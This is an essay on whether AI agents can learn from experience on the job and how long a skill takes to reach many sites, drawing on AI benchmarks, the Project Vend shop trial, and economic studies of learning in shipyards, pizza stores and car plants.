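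*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that agents need not learn as people do if long contexts and notes get the job done, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. It also gives reasons to doubt this approach, including the difficulty of retrieving the right information. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* objects more fundamentally that a learner can choose only among explanations it can consider, so a longer context won't help if the true one isn't among them.

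Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises the "big world hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed. The hypothesis is that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations must constantly change. This is a good argument against a model that never updates anything, but a weaker one against relying on frequent notes, since notes are also updates, though perhaps cruder ones.

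Amodei gave even odds that an AI would, within one to three years of February 2026, be as good as a human video editor who had worked with Patel for six months. His colleague Sholto Douglas had predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents shared messages in the Hugging Face attack. Pathways AI later still described current agents as struggling to absorb new knowledge from their work.

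### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

DeepMind showed in 2023 that a model with fixed weights could adapt quickly. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes its Adaptive Agent, which had trained on a huge variety of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. When researchers gave the agent new tasks, some with hidden rules about what happens when objects touch, it experimented and improved within a few minutes, about as fast as people did. Training on many tasks had taught it how to explore. But the new tasks came from the same simulated world, with similar objects and physics.

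ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a harder test of the same ability. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how efficiently the agent plays compared with people, so an agent that wastes a lot of moves before finishing earns little credit.

People can solve all the games. The foundation's revised *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that the best leading model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. The foundation later announced scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. This rise in less than six months makes it hard to argue that language models cannot learn the rules of a new environment.

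A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is used to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that uses OpenAI's context-management features. The 37-point difference therefore came from how the system handled its experience. This supports the view that better memory around a model can account for much of an agent's performance, but a company that installs an agent without such a harness may get considerably worse results from the same model.

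A game has fixed rules and immediately shows the result of an action, such as a door opening when the player presses a button. In an office, a badly worded contract may not cause problems until two years later, after several other things have changed.

### Tests that resemble work

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests learning in six settings closer to ordinary work, including programming, disease forecasting and sales prediction. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the table names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

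A capable model may do well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues ran each system both with and without its earlier experience. They calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without)/(maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, the gain is 15/60, or 25%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with its full history in context. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept structured notes instead. ACE, a more elaborate system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained only 8.6% and cost the most to run. Agents often stuck to early mistaken beliefs despite feedback, or gave too much weight to the latest examples.

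These results support Amodei's preference for long contexts over special memory systems, but the tested systems still missed most of the available improvement. The results predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may do much better. The benchmark tests a system in one environment at a time, so it can't show whether an agent's notes would help a copy at another company.

Other benchmarks test skill files more directly. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), agents work through five series of 100 subtasks, revising their skill files after each, and researchers compare these agents with ones that do each subtask separately. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) gives an agent two basic tasks before each advanced one. It compares agents that keep the whole experience in context with agents that write a short summary of it. If the summaries work nearly as well, operators could share them between thousands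 of instances using little compute.

### Agents in real firms

Customer support provides the clearest field evidence of AI spreading know-how inside a firm. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an assistant that suggested replies to more than 5,000 support workers. With it, workers resolved 14% more issues an hour on average. Novices and less skilled workers improved by 34%, while the most experienced gained little. The economists think the assistant, which had learned from past conversations, passed on some of the best workers' tacit knowledge. If so, it did what Szulanski's firms found difficult, at least for one kind of work. But the firm already had the conversations to train it on, and workers still decided what to send.

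Evidence from programming is mixed. Patel cited a study in which experienced developers working on code they knew well felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Tools that lack local knowledge help least when the user already has plenty of it. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable and estimated that programming models sped up its work by 15–20% overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. His figure is more recent than the study's, but he was estimating the value of his own company's product.

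AI can also increase coding activity more than it increases finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found increases of up to 180% in coding activity and 30% in releases. The AI's lack of local knowledge could explain the gap, but so could human review and approval.

Trials in which an agent runs a whole business show more directly what happens when it doesn't learn. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic let a version of Claude manage a small shop in its office for about a month. The agent lost money. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent understood the advice and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A better model or a firm rule in its instructions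 might have prevented the mistake.

Gwern's *"tech economics" directory* lists similar trials from 2026, including a café that lost money with a Gemini model running it. Many cafés run by people also lose money, so one loss is weak evidence about an agent's ability to learn. A better trial would open several similar shops and give only some of the agents notes from earlier shops.

### How many items a learner must see

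Suppose an agent that learns perfectly from experience arrives at a factory and has to choose between two machine settings. One produces 2% defective items and the other 3%. Results vary by chance, so the agent needs enough items from each setting to tell a real difference from luck.

A common standard allows a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (5% significance) and requires an 80% chance of detecting the real one (80% power). If the defect rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of items needed from each setting is about

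*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the two requirements. For rates of 2% and 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0487/0.0001, or about 3,800 items per setting.

A more intelligent agent still needs the 7,600 results if it sees only whether each item passed or failed and has to meet the same standard with a test of fixed size. A factory that makes 10,000 items a day can supply them in less than a day, but a workshop that makes 50 a day needs 152 days. "Hours to learn each site" could therefore be realistic for the factory and impossible for the workshop, even with identical agents.

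An able learner can still find ways to need fewer items:

| What the learner knows or measures | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Only pass or fail, at both settings | 3,800 per setting |
| The old setting's rate is reliably 2%, from long records | 1,750 at the new setting |
| Exact thickness, when thin coatings cause the defects | 525 per setting |
| Thickness, plus a measurement that explains 75% of its variation | 130 per setting |

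The third row assumes that thickness follows a normal distribution and that changing the setting shifts its average but not its spread. If 2% of items fall below the minimum thickness, the average is 2.05 standard deviations above that minimum, and if 3% do, it is 1.88 above, so the agent must detect a shift of about 0.17 standard deviations. Measuring thickness makes this easier because every item provides useful information, including the 97% or more that pass.

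The last row might describe a factory where most of the variation comes from the raw material. If the agent measures the material and adjusts for its effect, only a quarter of the variance remains, so the agent needs to test only a quarter as many items. Knowing which measurement to take can therefore save weeks of testing. Copying spreads that knowledge to every factory at once, but each factory still needs a sensor to measure the material.

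Experience elsewhere can also supply a good first guess. Suppose other factories have shown that one setting gives 2% defects and the other 3%, but the agent doesn't know which is better here. It decides to keep testing until the odds are 99 to 1. Starting from even odds, it needs about 1,100 items from each setting on average. If the other factories make the odds 9 to 1 in favour of the setting that is in fact better, it needs about 580. If they favour the wrong one by the same odds, it needs about 1,600. (These figures use a different standard of proof from the table, so the two sets are not directly comparable.)

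### What an agent can read or ask

A newcomer can learn much of what it has to know without such a test. An agent can read a company's contracts, product codes, spending limits and equipment manuals. It can ask who approves refunds or why one supplier gets paid early. In the database task from *Continual Learning Bench*, the designer could have told the agent in one sentence that electronics prices were in cents. Asawa and colleagues deliberately left out such hints to measure learning.

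Asking works only if someone knows the answer and thinks to give it. Written records go out of date, as the database did halfway through the task. In the earlier laboratory example, nobody knew that the schedule depended on the courier arriving before eight, so the second laboratory could not have learned this from a document or an employee. An agent could have discovered it by watching deliveries for a few days, if it could see the delivery times.

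Some things can be learned only by trying them. Amodei suggests that an AI video editor could study Patel's old interviews, past edits and audience comments, and question his staff. That might take an afternoon. But to find out whether a new style of opening raises the share of viewers who keep watching from 50% to 52%, the editor would need about 9,800 viewers for each version. A popular show could get them from one episode if the website let it show different openings to different viewers. Testing ways to persuade more guests to return for a second interview would take longer, because a weekly show would produce only 52 results a year.

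## How long it takes to reach many sites

An agent that needs 152 days to compare two machine settings in one small workshop would need about as long in any similar workshop, but a thousand agents could make the comparison in a thousand workshops at once. The time a skill takes to reach many sites therefore depends on how much work each site adds and how much of that work can be done in parallel.

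The time from choosing a site to working there has four parts:

1. General skill still missing is whatever the instance can't yet do anywhere, such as driving safely through floods.
2. Local learning means finding out what is peculiar to the site.
3. Proof means gathering evidence that the result is safe or good enough.
4. Equipment and permission cover construction, purchases, staff and licences.

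When an operator copies a fully trained instance, only the time spent developing the general skill is saved. Suppose a project needs 24 months to develop that skill, 4 for local learning, 6 for proof and 8 for equipment and permission. Done one after another, these steps take 42 months, and copying reduces the total to 18. If the equipment and permission are obtained during the other work, the total falls to 10. Learning the site instantly would then save only two more months, because equipment and permission would still take eight.

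The table applies this division to the cases. Some of the classifications are matters of judgement.

| Case | What took longest | Does copying shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis in their first city | General skill: 11 years in Phoenix, including the invention of the methods | Yes, later cities start with a finished driver |
| Robotaxis in a later city | Probably local learning and proof: 9 months of preparation in Tampa | Partly, since faults corrected elsewhere need no new work |
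| Robotaxis in floods and closed freeway lanes | General skill, then proof: at least 7 months | Only after someone finds a correction that works |
| Chip plants | Equipment: most of the four years before TSMC's Arizona plant reached high volume | Not the construction, though copies could replace scarce experts |
| Biological medicines | Proof: about a year for efalizumab, longer for alglucosidase in the US | Hardly |
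| Best practice inside firms | General skill the receiving unit lacked, then local learning | Yes for the missing skill, less for unknown features of the site |
| Household robots | General skill: whole jobs still often fail in unfamiliar homes | It spreads each improvement but doesn't supply the missing reliability |
| AI agents in workplaces | Local learning: from an afternoon of reading to months of waiting for results | Only where workplaces share the same facts |

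Waymo does not publish how much of its preparation time goes to learning and how much to proof, and the two are hard to separate because the same test drives serve both purposes. The division between general skill and local learning can also mislead. A problem that seems local, such as a car entering a closed lane in Phoenix, may be general if other cars with the same software do the same near San Francisco.

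### Wartime shipyards

Economists have measured how much experience carries over between workplaces that make nearly identical products. During the Second World War, American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels with a standard design. Because the ships were similar, differences in productivity between yards mostly reflect how each yard built them.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, estimated how a yard's output depended on its labour, its equipment and its accumulated knowledge. They allowed the knowledge to fade:

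*K*(*t*) = *λ* × *K*(*t* − 1) + *q*(*t*)

Here *K*(*t*) is the yard's stock of knowledge in month *t*, *q*(*t*) is the number of ships it built that month, and *λ* is the share of its knowledge that it keeps from one month to the next. If *λ* is 1, no knowledge is lost and *K* is the number of ships built so far, the usual measure of experience.

They estimated *λ* at around 0.75. A yard that stopped building would then keep only 0.75¹², or 3.2%, of its knowledge after a year. Even a yard that built ten ships every month would never have more than 40 ships' worth of knowledge, because at that level it would lose as much each month as it gained.

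Yards that began later were more productive than those that began early, which suggests they started with some of what the early yards had learned. But Argote and colleagues found no sign that a yard already in production benefited from what the others went on to learn. In AI terms, this is something like copying a model once at the start without regularly merging what the copies learn afterwards.

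Later studies of the shipyards used better records and revised parts of this account. Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) used data from the National Archives and found much less forgetting. A yard that lost 5% of its knowledge a month would keep 54% after a year, compared with about 3% if it lost 25% a month.

Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, also found more learning between yards. It was a significant source of productivity growth and may have contributed more than each yard's own experience. Yet they found that one yard's experience gave another only a small benefit, as measured by Spence's theta, which is 0 when a yard gains nothing from another's experience and 1 when it gains as much as from its own.

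Both findings can be true because there were many yards. Suppose 16 yards have each built 50 ships, and theta is 0.1. Each yard then gains the equivalent of 5 ships' experience from each of the other 15, or 75 in total, which is more than its own 50. If the yards shared everything, as Hinton's digital agents do, theta would be 1 and each yard would have the experience of 800 ships. Copies of an AI could come close to that figure where lessons from one yard apply in the others.

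Output per worker can rise without a rise in skill. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) found that the gains at Calship, one of the largest yards, were strongly associated with more equipment per worker and with lower quality. Its ships became more likely to develop serious fractures that endangered their crews. A manager who counted only ships per worker would have missed this decline in quality, since a hull may crack long after it leaves the yard, and an AI that learned from the same count could miss it too.

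### Pizza shops with different owners

Darr, Argote and Epple studied a much simpler business in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (1995). They collected weekly data for a year and a half from 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania. All the stores were franchises of the same corporation but had ten different owners.

The cost of making each pizza fell significantly as a store gained experience. Stores also benefited from the experience of other stores with the same owner, but not from that of stores with different owners. All 36 stores shared a brand and a parent company, so the know-how that didn't spread between owners was probably missing from the corporation's instructions. Owners have much more reason to share a good trick among their own stores than with somebody else's.

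The stores lost knowledge even faster than shipyards did in the early estimates. A store kept about 83% of its knowledge from one week to the next, so less than half would remain after four weeks without production. Darr and colleagues describe a business that had to keep relearning its work.

If staff turnover caused most of the forgetting in the pizza stores, AI copies would avoid most of it. But knowledge can also lose value because the work changes. A quick way to make a special-offer pizza is useless once the offer ends, however well the worker remembers it. That kind of knowledge would lose its value as fast for AI copies as it does for people.

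The barrier between owners could also remain after stores are automated. A company that runs its own AI in 36 stores can pool everything they record, and a developer that supplies ten rival owners could technically do the same. The owners might refuse, since each would be helping to improve its competitors' stores.

Distance can limit the spread of productivity gains even within one firm. In three garment factories in Bangladesh with more than 200 production lines in total, gains spread much more readily between nearby lines, while the complexity of the product made little difference. AI instances that exchange data over a network can share with a distant line as easily as with a nearby one.

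### A second shift in a car plant

Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used far more detailed records than the shipyard studies. They followed production at a major carmaker's assembly plant and could trace defects to hundreds of separate processes along the line. The average number of defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks.

The plant began with one shift and added a second some weeks later. The second shift's defect rate started close to the level the first shift had reached by then. If the workers themselves had held most of the knowledge, the second shift should have started near the first shift's early defect rate.

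Levitt and colleagues conclude that much of the learning came through the workers, but that the workers did not retain most of the knowledge. The plant had systems for measuring and improving its productivity, which could turn what a worker noticed into a lasting change. For example, if a worker reports that a door panel keeps slipping, an engineer can add a clamp, and the next person at that station fits the panel correctly without knowing it used to slip.

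Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't* reports that the same stations were prone to errors on both shifts. This fits the idea that the knowledge was in the plant, because two shifts with separate habits should have trouble at different stations. It is weaker evidence than the second shift's good start, since some stations may be difficult for anyone.

The second shift may also have had help that a distant plant would lack, such as training beside the first. A second shift does not always gain so much of the first shift's knowledge. When another plant added a second shift several months into production, a substantial part carried over, but not all of it. After that, each shift picked up only part of what the other was learning.

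If much of a plant's knowledge is in its clamps, layout and procedures, an AI that replaces the workers there benefits from that knowledge on its first day. It would spend little time on local learning because people have already improved the site. The same AI would do worse in a new building without the clamps, even if its weights came from the best instance in the old one. The owner would also have to copy the plant, as Intel did.

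An AI can put knowledge in the same places. It could ask for the clamp, correct the procedure or leave a note for the next instance, which would help people at the site as well as other instances. An operator that shares only weights would miss these improvements, so it should also record every physical change and the reason for it.

### A thousand sites

Suppose a skill has to reach 1,000 sites and each needs six months of work. One team working on one site at a time would take 500 years. Fifty teams would take ten years, and if work started at all the sites at once, it would take six months.

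These figures assume that each site takes as long as the one before. If the time falls by 20% with every doubling of the number of sites served, site number *n* takes

*T*(*n*) = 6 × *n*^(log₂ 0.8) ≈ 6 × *n*^−0.32 months

The second site takes 4.8 months, the fourth 3.8, and the thousandth about 20 days. In the table, the 50 teams are assumed to work in waves, with each wave using the lessons from all finished sites.

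| Organisation of the work | Every site takes six months | Time falls 20% with each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One team | 500 years | 79 years |
| Fifty teams | 10 years | just under 2 years |
| All sites together | 6 months | 6 months |

In the bottom row, all the sites start at once, so there are no earlier sites to learn from. This is still the fastest method, but it takes 500 team-years of work, about five times as much as the 50 teams need. An operator with cheap copies and plenty of equipment might accept that. The instances could also share what they find during the six months, which would shorten the work at every site.

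A fall of 20% with each doubling of the number built is an old rule of thumb for the labour needed to build an aeroplane, and nobody has established that it applies to opening new sites. Waymo's preparation time seems to have fallen faster. It was more than 36 months in San Francisco, its second city, and nine in Tampa, roughly its thirteenth, a fall of at least 40% with each doubling of the number of cities. But two cities are a poor basis for a curve, and some improvement comes with time regardless of experience. For military products in the Second World War, growing experience accounted for only about half of the fall in costs, and a general trend over time accounted for the rest.

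Scarce equipment could keep sites from all starting at once. If 1,000 sites each need a special machine and the supplier makes 200 a year, the last site waits five years for its machine, even if a trained instance was ready on the first day. More copies of the AI won't help unless they can increase the supplier's production.

Limited testing capacity can cause the same kind of queue. A laboratory that can approve ten sites a month needs 100 months, or more than eight years, to approve a thousand. The operator could build more laboratories, but a regulator might not let it staff them with copies of the system being tested.

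The 20-day figure depends on how closely the sites resemble each other. Suppose four and a half of the six months are spent on problems that sites have in common, and this time shrinks by 20% with each doubling. The other month and a half is spent on problems unique to each site. The thousandth site then takes about two months instead of 20 days, and the time never falls below a month and a half, however many sites follow. If the sites had nothing in common, the thousandth would take the full six months. Even then, all thousand could finish in six months if they started together, so differences between sites cause the most delay when there are too few teams or machines to work on all the sites at once.

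### When the delay is short and when it lasts

The thousand-site example supports the view that local learning is a minor delay. Six months is short compared with the years a person needs to learn a trade. Waymo already prepares several cities in parallel.

People can also learn at many sites at once. A chain that opens a thousand shops puts a different manager in each, but finding and training a thousand good managers is hard. Copying removes that difficulty. Copies are also more likely to learn from one another while they work, since most of the barriers that Szulanski found between units of a firm would be lower for them. Where mistakes do little harm and results come quickly, as in answering routine customer questions, a skill could reach most sites within weeks of the first success.

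Working in parallel can also shorten testing, because a thousand similar sites together soon complete the number of trouble-free trials that the rule of three requires. It can't shorten a test of fixed length, such as storing a medicine for its full shelf life. But if a thousand plants started a 24-month test on the same day, they would all finish two years later, so even a very slow test may only cause a delay.

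Slow testing becomes a barrier when the software or the site keeps changing. If a test takes six months and the operator changes the software every three, no version completes its test. The operator can stop improving the software, or argue that evidence from old versions still applies to new ones, as Waymo does when it combines miles driven by many releases. Changes at the site cause the same problem, because evidence gathered with last year's suppliers and customers may not apply to this year's.

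When errors could do serious harm, it is safer to start with a few sites. Suppose a fault appears about once in every 100 days of work at a site, and a correction takes two weeks. With 1,000 sites, the fault first appears within a few hours on average, but it then occurs about 140 more times before the correction is ready. With ten pilot sites, it takes about ten days to appear and then occurs once or twice more. The operator may prefer to start everywhere and find the fault quickly if each occurrence only spoils a batch of soap, but has to begin with a few sites if each could kill a patient.

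That caution need not add much time if the sites are similar. Ten pilot sites would take six months. The other 990 could then start together and, by the same 20% rule, finish in about three months. The whole programme would take about nine months instead of six. The delay grows if the pilots miss faults that occur only at other kinds of site, because the operator then needs a new round of pilots for each kind.

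At some sites, comparing settings may never be worth the effort. The small workshop would spend five months comparing its two settings to gain one percentage point of quality, which means one fewer defective item every two days. Its owner could reasonably decide to keep the old setting.
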